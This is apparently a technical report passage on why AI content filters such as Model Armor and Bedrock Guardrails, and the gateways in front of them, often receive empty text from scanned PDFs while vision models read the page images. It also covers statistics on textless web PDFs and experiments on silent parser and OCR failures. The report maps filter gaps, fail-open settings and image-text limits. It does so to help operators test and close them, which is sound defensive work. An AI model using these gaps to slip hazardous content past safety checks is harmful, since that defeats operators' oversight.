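Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their models receive extracted text along with the page images, but neither specifies whether the extraction includes OCR. Google refers to text "natively embedded" in the PDF, which suggests that Gemini gets no separate transcription of a scan. None of the three describes a way for the developer to get the extracted text back, so an operator's filter has to work from its own extraction, which may differ from the provider's even on a typed page. The three PDF guides also don't cover what a provider's own safety classifiers receive, which is a subject for safety product documentation.

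Apart from the small Bedrock test, this documentation describes how developers intend their systems to behave, not measured behavior. Even a correct description can go out of date quickly, since web fetch and OpenClaw both changed within six months. An operator can check a system by putting a harmless, distinctive sentence in an image-only PDF and sending it through the whole pipeline. If the model can repeat the sentence but the filter's input doesn't contain it, the system has the gap. The operator should repeat the test after changing the model, a setting or the software that prepares the files.

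## What content filters are documented to leave unread

Google and Amazon sell services that check a model's inputs and outputs, so operators don't have to build their own hazard filters. Both companies publish lists of what their services accept. These lists matter because model providers often give the model an image of every PDF page, whether or not the operator's filter can read it.

### Images inside files

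Model Armor is a Google Cloud service that screens prompts and responses for models running on Google's servers or elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual material, dangerous content, private data, malicious links and attempts to override a model's instructions. An application can submit text, PDFs, and Word, Excel or PowerPoint files. Since 25 June 2026 it can also submit separate images, but this feature is in preview, and the *Model Armor release notes* record no general release up to 21 October.

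Google says Model Armor extracts the text from a PDF and scans it. The overview also says that Model Armor "doesn't screen images embedded within files." Google doesn't mention scanned pages there, but a scanned page is normally an image stored in the PDF, so the exclusion appears to cover every scan. If so, Model Armor would check the cover sheet of the bridge survey but not the other thirty-nine pages.

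This is an inference from the wording. Google might have had in mind photographs and charts in typed documents, and Model Armor might still run OCR on a page with no text. The documentation for a related service, Sensitive Data Protection, makes that less likely. That service searches files for card numbers and other private information, and Google Cloud's *Supported file types and scanning modes* states that it uses OCR to scan images embedded in documents, in regions that support it. Google therefore describes OCR as a way to scan embedded images, and Model Armor's overview excludes embedded images.

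Model Armor can use Sensitive Data Protection for its private-data filter. If that filter reads embedded images, it could catch a card number on a scanned page even when the dangerous-content filter received nothing. An operator should therefore test the dangerous-content filter directly, using harmless text that reliably triggers it when typed.

The operator can also render each page as an image and submit the images. According to the overview, image screening inspects text within images as well as their visual content. Each image must be a JPEG, PNG or BMP of at most 4 MB, each request can contain only one image, and the feature works only in Google's US and EU multi-regions. The bridge survey would take forty requests, so at the default quota of 1,200 requests a minute, a project that used Model Armor for nothing else could screen thirty such documents a minute. That is slow for a large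 search service but probably acceptable for a company's internal tool.

### Coverage by route

Many customers turn on Model Armor inside another Google Cloud product instead of calling it directly, and that product may send it less than the direct interface accepts. Google Cloud's *Overview* of these integrations lists what each one screens and which ones check grounding data, the retrieved material a model bases its answer on.

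| Route to Model Armor | Kinds of content | Traffic screened |
|---|---|---|
| Direct interface | Text, documents, separate images | Whatever the application submits |
| Gemini Enterprise, an assistant for companies | Text, documents | Prompts, answers, grounding data, web search results |
| Apigee, which manages traffic between programs | Text | Prompts, answers, grounding data, web search results |
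| Agent Runtime, which runs agents | Text | Prompts, answers, grounding data, web search results |
| Agent Gateway | Text | Traffic to and from agents |
| Google's tool servers | Text | Tool calls and their results |
| Service Extensions | Text | Network traffic to models, agents and tool servers |
| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Text | Requests to Gemini models and their responses |

The last row is the most serious for attached files. Developers use the Agent Platform to call Gemini models, which process PDF pages as images. Google states that this integration doesn't support screening prompts that contain documents or images, so even a fully typed PDF can't be screened. Google doesn't say there whether such a request fails or goes through unscreened.

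The integrations that check web search results come closest to the hazard filter described at the start, because they check the retrieved material itself before the model answers from it. Except in Gemini Enterprise, they check only text. If a search tool returns a scanned report as an empty string, neither Model Armor nor the model receives any of its content. If the agent then opens the original PDF and sends it to a vision-capable model, the earlier check of the search result doesn't cover the pages.

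### Conflicting accounts of Gemini Enterprise

Google's overview of the integrations states that images in documents are not screened in Gemini Enterprise. However, Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise* states that when a user uploads a file directly to the assistant, Model Armor screens images, including those inside documents. If an image violates the company's policy, the assistant discards the whole file.

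Google Cloud stated in an earlier version of the same guide that Model Armor didn't screen images embedded in documents, which is consistent with the overview. The simplest explanation is that Google has since extended the integration and hasn't yet updated the overview. If so, a scanned page in an uploaded PDF should now reach the filter as an image.

Documentation of this kind is better evidence that a filter has a gap than that it has none. A company has little reason to deny a capability its product has, so an explicit exclusion was probably true when it was written, though it may now be out of date if the product has improved. A statement that a product screens images in documents doesn't show that the filter receives every page at a legible size, or how much of the text it recognises. Google gives no recall figure for scanned pages in any of this documentation.

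Even in the newer guide, image screening covers only files that a user uploads to the assistant. A scan that the assistant finds in the company's archive would arrive as grounding data instead. Model Armor could still check its words if the company had run OCR when it indexed the archive. According to the guide, this Model Armor integration also doesn't screen interactions with custom agents that a company has built with Google's developer tools.

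### Skipped, failed and clean checks

A filter can report that it found nothing, or that it didn't run. Software that treats the second result as the first will let unchecked content through. Model Armor reports the two in separate fields. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*, a reference page for developers, defines these fields as follows:

The match state records whether any filter found something. The two values in use are "match found" and "no match found", which Google says means that the input passed all filters. Each filter also has an execution state, either success or skipped. A server error or a missing permission can cause a skip. The invocation result for the whole call is success if all filters ran, partial if some were skipped or failed, and failure if all were.

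The match state has no value for "not checked", so an application that doesn't also read the invocation result could treat a skipped check as a pass. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot* page, Model Armor can skip the private-data filter if its settings are stored in a different region from the service, or if an account lacks the right role. An image sent to a region without image screening produces a failure.

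Size limits can also stop a check. Model Armor has skipped files and text larger than 4 MB since September 2025, according to its release notes. A forty-page scan would exceed this limit if its pages averaged more than about 100 kilobytes, as colour scans often do. Text length is limited separately, and in August 2026 Google raised the limit for the main safety filters to 65,536 tokens, or roughly ninety full pages. Under a rule announced in July 2025, a filter given text over its limit reports a match if it finds one and otherwise reports that it skipped detection. This is sensible because the unread text could still contain a match.

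Google describes no equivalent state for a PDF from which Model Armor could extract no text. The filters might run successfully on an empty string and return "no match found" and "success", as they would for a harmless typed document. Model Armor might also add a warning, because each filter's result can include messages. The documentation doesn't settle this, but sending Model Armor a blank scan would show what it returns.

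With a count of the characters checked, operators could see when a filter had left text unread. According to Model Armor's reference page, the virus scanner reports how many bytes it scanned, and the private-data filter can return the text it extracted from an image. The dangerous-content result includes neither a count nor the extracted text, so an operator has to extract the text separately to audit a document page by page.

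The operator also has to decide what happens when the filter is down. In Gemini Enterprise, an administrator can let conversations continue unscreened or block them all. Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise* says that blocking is the default if a developer configures the service through its programming interface and omits this setting. By contrast, Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a company that makes software for testing AI applications, reports that Vertex, now called the Agent Platform, can skip screening and continue if Model Armor is unavailable. Promptfoo concludes that an ordinary answer from the model doesn't prove screening ran, and advises developers to log skipped and failed checks separately from clean ones.

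Neither choice would help with a scan if the filter ran normally on an empty string. The setting in Gemini Enterprise applies when the service is unavailable or fails to process something, and here the service would have reported success. The audit logs that Google recommends for Gemini Enterprise might not reveal the problem either. They record the filter's verdicts but, to protect privacy, omit users' queries and the assistant's responses, so an auditor could see that a request had passed but not how little text the filter had received.

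### The hundred-word limit in Bedrock Guardrails

Amazon's equivalent service is Bedrock Guardrails, which developers can apply to models on Bedrock and, through a separate interface, to models hosted elsewhere. It originally filtered text, but AWS later extended its content filters to images (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters*, 2025). Customers choose whether a filter applies to text, images or both.

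AWS's *GuardrailContentBlock* defines the blocks in which a developer submits content to a guardrail. Each block contains either text or an image, and there is no type for documents. To have a PDF checked this way, the developer must first extract its text or render its pages as images. The definition doesn't cover what a guardrail does with a PDF attached to an ordinary model request, so a developer who attaches PDFs that way needs to test whether the guardrail checks them.

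Rendering the pages as images seems the obvious solution for a scan, and the size limits allow it. AWS accepts up to twenty PNG or JPEG images per request, each up to 8,000 by 8,000 pixels and 4 MB. A US letter page scanned at 300 dots per inch is 2,550 by 3,300 pixels, so the thirty-nine scanned pages of the bridge survey would fit into two requests.

For images that contain text, Amazon's filter evaluates only the first 100 words. A full page of single-spaced type has about 500, so the filter would check about a fifth of it, perhaps the heading and the opening paragraph, while a model given the same image could read the whole page. The limit makes little difference for a photograph with a caption or a slogan, which is probably what Amazon designed the feature for.

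Sending page images to both the filter and the model closes the gap left by text-based filters only if the image filter reads everything it accepts. A filter that reads a fifth of each page would catch some hazardous scans, but probably not many if the hazardous passage could be anywhere on the page.

Cutting each page into strips of fewer than 100 words would work around the limit. With five strips to a page, the survey would become 195 images in ten requests, taking about eight seconds at Amazon's default rate of 25 images a second. The cuts would also separate sentences from their context. Running OCR and submitting the text is simpler and lets the filter evaluate longer passages together.

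### Gateways between the application and the filter

Companies that use several models often route requests through a gateway, a program that forwards each request to the right model and can call a filter on the way. The gateway determines what the filter receives. A company that reads in Google's documentation that Model Armor screens PDFs might turn it on in its gateway and reasonably assume that its PDFs are being screened.

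The Bifrost gateway doesn't send files or PDFs to Model Armor, according to its documentation. It can send standalone images if the operator turns this on, but each goes in its own request because Model Armor doesn't accept text and images together. Bifrost can also extract images from a conversation and send them to Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, but it can't send PDF attachments there either. The exclusion covers typed PDFs as well as scans, so an operator who tests the system with any PDF should notice it.

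LiteLLM, another gateway, has submitted attached PDFs and Office files to Model Armor since version 1.92.0, according to a third-party copy of its documentation. It recognises attachments whose contents are in the request itself. It passes images in the request to the model without scanning them.

A scanned page could therefore pass through LiteLLM unread in two ways. If the user attaches the PDF, LiteLLM sends it to Model Armor, which apparently screens only its text. If the application renders the page and attaches the picture, LiteLLM doesn't send it to Model Armor, although Model Armor could have screened it as a separate image. A test with a typed PDF wouldn't reveal either problem, because Model Armor can screen the typed text.

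A third gateway, agentgateway, sends Model Armor the system prompt, the text of messages and the results of tool calls. It includes tool results by default, which helps with retrieval because fetched documents often appear there. If a request contains no text of the kinds the operator has selected, agentgateway skips the call to Model Armor, so Model Armor's logs would contain no entry for a message that consisted only of an attachment.

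The table compares how the three gateways would treat a scanned page on its way to Model Armor, assuming the page has no text layer.

| Gateway | Page inside an attached PDF | Page attached as a separate image |
|---|---|---|
| Bifrost | Not sent | Sent if the operator turns images on |
| LiteLLM | Sent, but Model Armor apparently doesn't read the scan | Not sent |
| agentgateway | Not sent | Not sent |

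For quicker checks, an application can stream text to Model Armor in small pieces as it arrives, but this mode doesn't accept files or images, according to Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses*. The ordinary mode accepts a PDF only if the application declares the file type, because Model Armor doesn't detect it. Without the declaration, the request fails, which is safer than skipping the check as long as the application stops when that happens.

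The names of settings can also be misleading. LangChain, a library for building AI applications, has a component that submits prompts to Model Armor, with an option named "fail_open". According to LangChain's source code, in an older version of the component this option lets through prompts that Model Armor has checked and flagged as unsafe. A developer who turned it on to keep an application running during outages would also have turned off blocking.

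Some vendors document running OCR before the check. NeuralTrust, which sells a gateway named TrustGate, describes an optional document analyzer that opens uploaded files, runs OCR where needed and applies its detectors to the extracted text. The detectors look for personal data and attempts to manipulate the model, so reading a scanned technical report would not by itself lead TrustGate to block it as hazardous. NeuralTrust also calls documents "a blind spot for most AI security tooling", but it gives no figures and the claim helps sell its product.

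### General moderation and hazardous knowledge

Companies buy the larger filtering services mainly to keep chatbots from producing abuse, leaking private data or obeying instructions hidden in a document. A filter for hazardous technical knowledge must instead recognise a dangerous procedure in a scientific paper that may contain nothing abusive, private or manipulative.

Model Armor's nearest category is dangerous content, which Google defines as content that "promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services, and activities." A technical document could meet that definition by enabling an activity without promoting it. Whether the filter flags such a document depends partly on the threshold. Google advises customers to start the general safety filters at the high or medium setting. The high setting flags only content that is nearly certain to violate the policy, and Google recommends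 against the lowest threshold for these categories because it blocks too much harmless material. These settings are reasonable for a customer-service chatbot, but they would tend to make the filter miss more borderline technical text.

Bedrock's image filters cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attacks on the prompt. None of these categories is specific to chemistry, biology or computer security, though misconduct might overlap with them. Adding OCR in front of either service would give the filter the missing words, but an operator could not assume it would then catch 95 percent of hazardous scanned pages, the recall used in the worked example for hazardous pages with text.

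AI laboratories build more specialised classifiers for these subjects, including Anthropic's exchange classifier. Google's and Amazon's product pages don't show what that classifier receives, and a weakness in Model Armor doesn't imply one at Anthropic. To show that its classifier covers scans, a laboratory would have to specify whether the classifier receives page images or only extracted text, and whether it receives files returned by tools as well as those a user attaches. A general statement that a classifier checks inputs and outputs would leave both points open, since it would be true even if the classifier received only an empty string from a scan.

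## How many PDFs yield no text

The harm from a filter receiving empty strings depends partly on how many PDFs yield no text. Published figures for web PDFs vary from 8% to 29%, largely because researchers counted different things. All figures in this table are percentages of files.

| Source | Share | Files counted | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, whole collection | 29% | 1.29 billion web PDFs, 2013–2025 | Files that software sent to OCR |
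| Hugging Face, labelled sample | 10% | 1,388 files that the crawler stored whole | Files that the team judged to need OCR |
| Hugging Face, labelled sample | 36% | 232 files that the crawler cut short | Files that the team judged to need OCR |
| *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* | 8.1% | 7.9 million web PDFs, 2021 | Files with no text at all when OCR is off |
| Turski and colleagues | 18% | 967 web PDFs, 2022 | Scans |
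| *RefinedGAW* | 14% | 15.0 million German academic PDFs, 2012–2025 | Files that failed or gave 300 characters or fewer after OCR |

### Files sent to OCR

Hugging Face's 29 percent comes from the largest collection and is the easiest figure to misread. It counts the 368.8 million files that software sent to OCR when the team built the FinePDFs training set, and many of those files probably had a usable text layer.

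Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, kept only the first megabyte of each file during this period. Hugging Face's team downloaded the longer PDFs again where it could. According to its dataset card, it then sent all 131.0 million of them to OCR without first checking whether they needed it. Of the other 1.16 billion files, the software sent 237.8 million to OCR, or about 21 percent.

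The classifier was tuned to miss few scans, and it also flagged files that did not need OCR. In a hand-labelled sample, the team judged that 144 of the 1,388 files Common Crawl had stored whole needed OCR, about half the rate at which the classifier sent such files to OCR. The team judged that 83 of the 232 files Common Crawl had cut short needed it.

If these rates hold across the whole collection, about 167 million files, or 13 percent, needed OCR. This estimate is rough because Hugging Face describes the sample only as a subset of its documents, and because chance alone could move the 36 percent by about six points either way in a sample of 232 files.

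The estimate is probably too low because some files are missing. Large files are more often scans, presumably because images take up more space than text, and the team could not download 141 million of the 303 million large files it tried to recover. If 36 percent of the missing files also needed OCR, the share would rise to about 15 percent. About 13 to 15 percent is therefore a better estimate from FinePDFs than 29 percent, though a file can need OCR and still contain some text.

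### Files with no text at all

The 8.1 percent in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* is the figure closest to the share of PDFs in which a text filter would find no text. It comes from a public corpus that includes full versions of the files Common Crawl had cut short. According to Digital Corpora's *CC-MAIN-2021-31-PDF-UNTRUNCATED Metadata*, the corpus builders ran Apache Tika on every file with OCR turned off. Tika found no words in about 640,000 files.

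Some of those files are not scans. The corpus contains encrypted files, damaged files and files that are not PDFs, but these probably account for a small share of the total. A separate tool, pdfinfo, failed to read about 39,000 files normally. Even if Tika extracted no text from any of them, they would make up only 6 percent of the textless files. Other textless files may be photographs or drawings that contain no words.

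The 8.1 percent figure also omits many files that contain scanned pages, because a single typed word is enough for a file to count as having text. The bridge survey would count because of its cover sheet. A scan with a stored OCR layer also counts, even if the OCR is poor.

Turski and colleagues found a higher share, 175 scans among 967 hand-labelled files, but they did not separate scans that already had OCR text from scans that had none. They also took at most three files per language from any one website, with a lower limit for English and German, so a small organisation with a few old scans counted almost as much as a site that generates PDFs automatically. FinePDFs had no such limit, and it includes hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records from one site. If the biggest sites publish mostly born-digital files, the limit would raise the share of scans.

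Another 321 files in that sample, or 33 percent, were born-digital but still needed OCR because they had text inside images. The remaining 471 files, or 49 percent, did not need OCR. Turski and colleagues used a strict standard, counting a file as needing OCR even if its only image text was a background logo, so the two shares together do not show that half of all web PDFs hide important text from a parser.

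*RefinedGAW* ran OCR on every page and then discarded the 14 percent of files that failed or produced 300 characters or fewer. That figure can't show how many files lacked a text layer, because a typed notice of two sentences would be discarded and a long scan that OCR read well would be kept. It does suggest that OCR leaves some files with little or no text. In FinePDFs, about 50.6 million of the files sent to OCR, also 14 percent, failed and were dropped, compared with 1 percent of the files sent to direct extraction.

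The meaning of "no text" varies. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a dataset of scanned books from Harvard Library, treats a volume as textless if its OCR text has fewer than 100 tokens. Its developers chose that cutoff because some volumes have a few scanned pages but no meaningful text. A cutoff of zero would have counted such a volume as having text if the OCR output contained even a few stray characters.

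### Files, pages and words

*Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* points out that the published rates for sending PDFs to OCR count files, while a model reads pages and words. Scans' share of pages can be very different from their share of files. Suppose 10 of 100 files are textless scans and the other 90 have twenty pages each. If every scan is a two-page letter, scans make up about 1 percent of the pages. If every scan is a 200-page report, they make up about 53 percent.

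In real collections, text is spread unevenly across files. In the 2021 corpus, half of all the extracted words came from 3 percent of the files that had any text. Files of more than fifty pages were 5 percent of all files but held 54 percent of the words, while portrait-format files of one to three pages were 46 percent of all files and held 6 percent of the words.

Counting pages instead of files could raise or lower the share of scans. The files that Common Crawl had cut short were 23 percent of the files in the 2021 corpus but held 63 percent of the words. Hugging Face's labels suggest that such files are more often scans, so scans might be common among long documents. But a scan takes up more space per page, so a ten-page scan can exceed one megabyte as easily as a much longer typed report.

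A count of extracted words also leaves out the missing text, because a textless scan adds nothing to the total. A 400-page scan therefore counts the same as a blank page. To find the share of words that a parser misses, researchers would have to run OCR on the scans and compare the result with the text layer. *RefinedGAW* applies OCR but reports no comparison with the files' own text layers.

An earlier count, in *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads*, put the share of pages sent to OCR at 8.1 percent. The share of files without text in the 2021 corpus is also 8.1 percent, but the match is a coincidence, since one figure counts pages and the other counts files in an unrelated collection.

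### Collections where scans are common

Many large collections of PDF text don't show how many PDFs yield no text, because their builders left scans out. *PubMed-OCR* (2026) notes that any corpus built with a parser largely excludes image-only pages, since the parser recovers nothing from them. Such a corpus would contain few scans even if the original collection had many.

Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *GovScape*, built a search system for 10.0 million US government PDFs with 71.0 million pages. Their software drops every page without embedded text, but they do not report how many pages it dropped. They say these pages may hold only images or come from documents digitised without OCR. They had already removed about 517,000 files of more than fifty pages, so a count of the dropped pages would leave out the longest files.

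The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) publishes every patent granted since 1790 as a PDF made from single-page images, according to its *Patent Grant Multi-Page PDF Images*. This includes patents granted today, so a recent date does not reliably show that a document in this collection was born digital. The description does not mention a text layer. One sample record in FinePDFs is a design patent filed in 2016, which Hugging Face's classifier sent to OCR even though Common Crawl had stored the whole file.

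The text of many patents is also available separately from the PDFs. In 2008, USPTO's *Patent Full Text and Image Database* held the full text of more than 3 million patents from 1976 onwards, but only basic details for more than 4 million older ones. By 2012, USPTO's *Patent Grant Data Products* also listed OCR text for patents from 1920 to 1979. A filter can therefore read a patent if the search tool retrieves the text version, but may get no text if the tool opens the official PDF.

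The evidence is thinner for theses and technical reports. *ScanBank* (2021) includes a set of Massachusetts Institute of Technology theses scanned from paper, but it doesn't give the share of scans in thesis collections generally. No comparable count seems to exist for older journals. In 2016, Free Law Project reported a million image-only court records in a single archive, but we can't calculate a percentage without the archive's total.

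### Text layers that contain the wrong text

A scan with a bad text layer counts as readable in most of these figures. In one collection, bad text layers were more common than missing text. Wannasiwaporn, Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *ICJ-Graph*, ran two checks on each of 3,989 written pleadings and hearing records from the International Court of Justice, some of them decades old.

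The first check sent any document averaging fewer than 40 characters per page to OCR. It found 76 scans, or 1.9 percent of the documents. The second check tested each page for garbled text. It flagged 43 documents as garbled throughout and another 464 as garbled on some pages, for a total of 12.7 percent.

By this count, 507 documents had some garbled text and 76 were scans with no text, a ratio of nearly seven to one. A filter that checked only for the presence of text would have caught the scans and accepted the garbled documents. The ratio overstates the difference in lost text, since most of the 507 were only partly garbled, and it depends on the accuracy of an automatic detector. The length check may also have missed some scans. A hundred-page document with two typed pages of 2,500 characters each would average 50 characters a page and pass, even if the other 98 pages were images.

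Old scans can have fairly clean text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish writing from before 1918, includes 3.11 billion words of OCR text from the Internet Archive. Its developers searched for signs of corruption, such as a digit joined to a letter or a long word without vowels, and found them in 1.83 percent of the words, compared with 0.26 percent in clean transcriptions. They attributed the difference of 1.57 percentage points to OCR. That is about eight words on a 500-word page, and no scanned document was mostly noise.

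A text classifier could probably still work at that error rate if the errors were spread evenly. But the test can't detect a mistake that produces another plausible word, so the true error rate is higher. Which words OCR gets wrong might also matter, because a classifier for technical hazards may rely on a few rare terms and numbers.

On about 0.1 percent of pages, Hugging Face's OCR model generated whole passages of text that weren't on the page. These pages were blank or mostly pictures, so a filter would lose little text there.

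The 2021 corpus could be used for a much larger count of garbled text. For each file, Digital Corpora publishes the percentage of characters with no known Unicode equivalent and a measure of how many words fall outside the detected language's common vocabulary. A high value on the second measure may indicate garbled text, but a specialised paper with many rare terms could also score high. Digital Corpora does not publish a total for either problem.

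### What the counts leave out

These figures don't measure what an AI agent retrieves when it researches a technical question. A crawl includes menus, forms and racing results that an agent would rarely open. Search also changes the mix of PDFs the agent finds, because image-only pages have no entry in a text index.

Some archived PDFs are no longer available on the live web. In August 2026, *RefinedGAW* tried to download a sample of its PDFs again and recovered 83 percent of those in the June 2025 crawl but only 18 percent of those in the February 2013 crawl. If scans are more common among the older files, a count from an archive would overstate how many scans an agent could find online.

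Scans could be much more common in technical research than on the web overall. In interviews for *Beyond Text* (2025), many materials scientists said they often consulted technical reports from the 1950s to the 1970s that were originally typewritten. Several participants worked with scanned documents, which did not always have OCR text. The interviews don't provide a percentage.

The counts also don't show how hazardous material is divided between scans and text, which the recall formula requires. If a filter catches 95 percent of hazardous pages with text and none of those without, its overall recall is 87 percent when s is 8.1 percent and 67 percent when s is 29 percent. Neither result estimates any real filter's recall, because both values of s describe ordinary files rather than hazardous pages, and the true s could be lower or higher than either.

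## Tests of failed extraction and of what happens to an empty result

If about one web PDF in twelve yields no text, a busy retrieval system will encounter such files every day. Whether an unread page gets past the filter depends on how each program in the chain reports an empty result and what the next program does with it.

### A silent failure, step by step

One example is page 12 of the bridge survey, a scan with no text layer, in a system that gives the filter parsed text and the model page images.

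| Step | What happens | What the software records |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The parser opens the file, finds no characters on the page and returns an empty string | Success |
| Filtering | The classifier scores the empty string, and the score falls below the threshold | No hazard found |
| Delivery | The system renders the page and sends the image to the model | Page delivered |
| Logging | The system stores the verdict beside the document's name | Checked and passed |

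A neural classifier used as a hazard filter gives a score to any input, even an empty string. If most of its training text was harmless, it will probably give the empty string a low score, regardless of what is on the page.

Software faults usually come to light when something crashes or a user complains. When a filter fails to extract text from a scanned page, nothing crashes, and the user has no reason to complain because the model has read the page and answered the question well.

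### How parsers and loaders treat a scan

The people who write parsers warn developers about scans. The pypdf documentation recommends OCR for image-only pages. *Text Extraction Strategies with PyMuPDF*, from Artifex, the company behind the PyMuPDF library, says that direct extraction "fails completely with scanned documents." But a developer reads those warnings once, while writing the program, and at run time the program gets only a string.

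According to its *Change Log*, PyMuPDF raises one error for a zero-length file and another for a file whose structure is beyond repair. A scan fits neither case, since the file is valid and every page is intact. PyMuPDF's *Recipes* describes a test that people can do by hand. If a viewer displays text that the cursor can't select, the page may be an image.

This is a reasonable way to build a parser. Books have blank pages and reports have full-page photographs, and raising an error at each one would annoy most users. But whoever connects the parser to a hazard filter has to write the missing check.

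Many developers never call the parser directly but use a loader, a component that opens a file and returns its text in a standard form. LangChain documents a simple PDF loader, built on pypdf, that returns one object per page and "will not parse text in images, tables or scanned PDF pages." A scanned page therefore produces the same type of object as any other page, with little or no text in its text field. LangChain's guide to the loader shows that developers must turn on the reading of text inside images themselves, and the line that would do this for pypdf is commented out in the examples in LangChain's parser reference.

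One contributor changed LangChain's community package to display a warning when PyMuPDF finds no text on a page, so that users would know "some pages are lost during this process." The warning helps a developer who is watching the output, but it doesn't normally stop the program, so a later filter would still get the empty page unless someone had written code to act on the warning.

Requesting OCR does not guarantee that text will be extracted. In *Image parsing with PyPDF loader not working as described in documentation*, a LangChain user reported that text extraction from images no longer worked in version 0.3.27 of the package, although the code followed the tutorial and specified an OCR engine. This is one person's report about one version, but an operator with a text filter would want a test to catch this kind of fault after each update.

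### Cutting 1.8 million PDFs short

The largest experiment on failed extraction used truncated files. For *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, Luca Foppiano of the Common Crawl Foundation took the 1,829,061 PDFs that Common Crawl had originally stored only in part and that the 2021 corpus holds in full. Foppiano cut each one at 1 MiB (slightly over a megabyte) to recreate the fragment Common Crawl had stored, then ran two parsers on both the fragment and the whole file: PyMuPDF and PDFium, the PDF engine in the Chromium browser.

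The results cover the 1,225,130 files that both parsers processed and whose full version contained text. An empty result from one of these fragments therefore always means that text was lost.

| Result on the cut files | PyMuPDF | PDFium |
|---|---|---|
| Files that opened | 98.9% | 3.3% |
| Files that yielded no text | 72.4% | 96.8% |
| Pages recovered | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Words recovered | 11.4% | 1.4% |

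On the undamaged versions of the same files, the two parsers' word counts agreed to within 1.7 percent, so the difference comes from how they handle damage. A PDF contains a table giving the position of each object in the file, and the cut often removes it. PyMuPDF rebuilds the table, so it can open the file and count the pages, but it returns no text because the pages' contents usually lay beyond the cut. PDFium doesn't try to rebuild the table and returns an error because it can't open the file.

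Subtracting the files that didn't open from those that yielded no text gives a rough count of silent failures, meaning files that opened normally but came back empty. PyMuPDF failed silently on at least 71 percent of files, or some 870,000, and PDFium on about 0.1 percent, or roughly 1,200. PyMuPDF recovered eight times as much text, so someone building a training set would prefer it. PDFium's behaviour is easier to handle in a safety check, because the calling program at least gets a signal that it has no text.

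Foppiano repeated the test with files cut at 5 MiB, the limit that Common Crawl adopted in March 2025. On 316,174 files, PyMuPDF's share of recovered words rose from 3.3 to 13.2 percent, but 77.6 percent of the files still yielded no text. Another 800 files yielded text at the smaller cut but not at the larger one, so file size is not a safe way to predict whether a repair will work.

In Foppiano's experiment, ten of the sixty-four PyMuPDF batches produced nothing because of technical errors, such as running out of memory, and the remaining files are not a random sample. Foppiano did not test scans or run OCR.

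The general lesson still applies to scans. A parser can report success when it has only opened the file, so a system that counts successful parses may be counting empty strings. The difference between PDFium and PyMuPDF probably does not carry over, so an operator who chose PDFium for its strictness would gain nothing on scans. An intact scan has no structural faults, so PDFium should open it as readily as PyMuPDF does, and both should return an empty string without an error.

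A cut file is also less dangerous than a scan in one respect. Foppiano points out that software can render a page only if its contents lie inside the fragment, and in that case a parser can extract its text too. A vision-capable model would therefore get no picture of the missing pages. This protection depends on the filter and the model using the same copy. If a search service screens the fragment in its archive and then lets an agent download the whole file from the original website, the filter could miss even ordinary typed pages. The higher limit makes such cases rarer, but it would still have cut about 6 percent of the files in the 2021 corpus, and those files hold 30 percent of its text.

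### How well software detects pages that need OCR

The parser doesn't distinguish a scan from a blank page, so a separate tool has to. Hugging Face's classifier had an F1 of 0.71, slightly better than the 0.67 that the detector in MinerU, an existing document-extraction tool, scored on the same files.

F1 is calculated from two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of flagged files that really need OCR. Recall, which in this case means the share of files needing OCR that the detector flags, is R:

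F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A score of 0.71 could describe a detector that flags 90 percent of scans, with 59 percent of its flags correct, or one that misses 41 percent of scans, with 90 percent of its flags correct. The first would be tolerable for a hazard filter, since a false alarm only causes some unnecessary OCR, but the second would be poor. Hugging Face's threshold favours catching more scans over avoiding false alarms.

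The lead over MinerU is also small, and gives little basis for ranking the two detectors. The team held out a fifth of its labelled files for testing. If that fifth resembled the rest, it contained about 324 files, of which about 45 needed OCR. A detector that found 32 of the 45 and raised 13 false alarms would score 0.71. One that found two fewer scans and raised two more false alarms would score 0.67.

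Hugging Face's classifier was also faster, at 7.8 documents a second against 5.1, perhaps partly because the team left out a measurement of how much of each page an image covers. That measurement would have taken too much computation for more than a billion files. A service that opens a few dozen documents for one question can include it, so a detector built for retrieval could do better than one built for a crawl.

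Published accuracy figures for smaller tools need careful reading. Preocr, a Python package that predicts whether a file needs OCR, scored 100 percent accuracy in a recent validation reported by its developers. Only two of the 27 test files needed OCR, and a detector that caught only half of all scans would still get both right one time in four. Accuracy is also a misleading measure on such a mix, because a program that never recommended OCR would have scored 93 percent (25 of 27). The developers warn that the sample is small and advise users to test the package on their own documents.

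Other tools are more useful for the detail they return than for an overall score. PDF Oxide's *Classify PDF Pages* describes a check that examines each page's character counts, image area, invisible text (the usual form of a stored OCR layer) and garbled characters without rendering the page. The check returns a verdict, a confidence score, a coded reason and the measurements behind them. An operator could record all of this in the filter's log so that a reviewer could later see why a page went unread.

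Some detectors work from the page image instead. Daniel van Strien (username davanstrien) published one called *ocr-decision-0.8b*, a model of 0.9 billion parameters that covers 13 languages. This approach suits mixed pages because it can detect a scanned letter under a typed heading, however many characters the heading has. It takes more compute than counting characters, though a system that renders pages for its main model already does part of that work.

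### OCR that fails without coming back empty

A system that sends every suspect page to OCR can still receive a bad result, and checking for an empty string won't always reveal it. Many recent OCR tools are vision-capable models that generate a transcription word by word, and they sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach their output limit. *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* (van Strien, 2026) tested the saved output of 26 such models on 2,165 pages from old natural history books and journals. It found that 19 of the models got stuck on at least one page, and that the worst got stuck on more than 6 percent of pages.

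Given a blank page from an 1881 entomology journal, one model produced "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times. Three other models produced it only once. No content was lost, because the page was blank, but a filter would have received fluent English and passed it, and a record of characters checked would have shown a full page of text.

Loops are more serious on pages with real content. A transcription may begin correctly and then start to repeat, so the filter could get the top of the page but not the rest. The software that runs the model normally reports whether the model stopped at the output limit, and an operator who keeps that signal can catch most of these cases with no extra processing.

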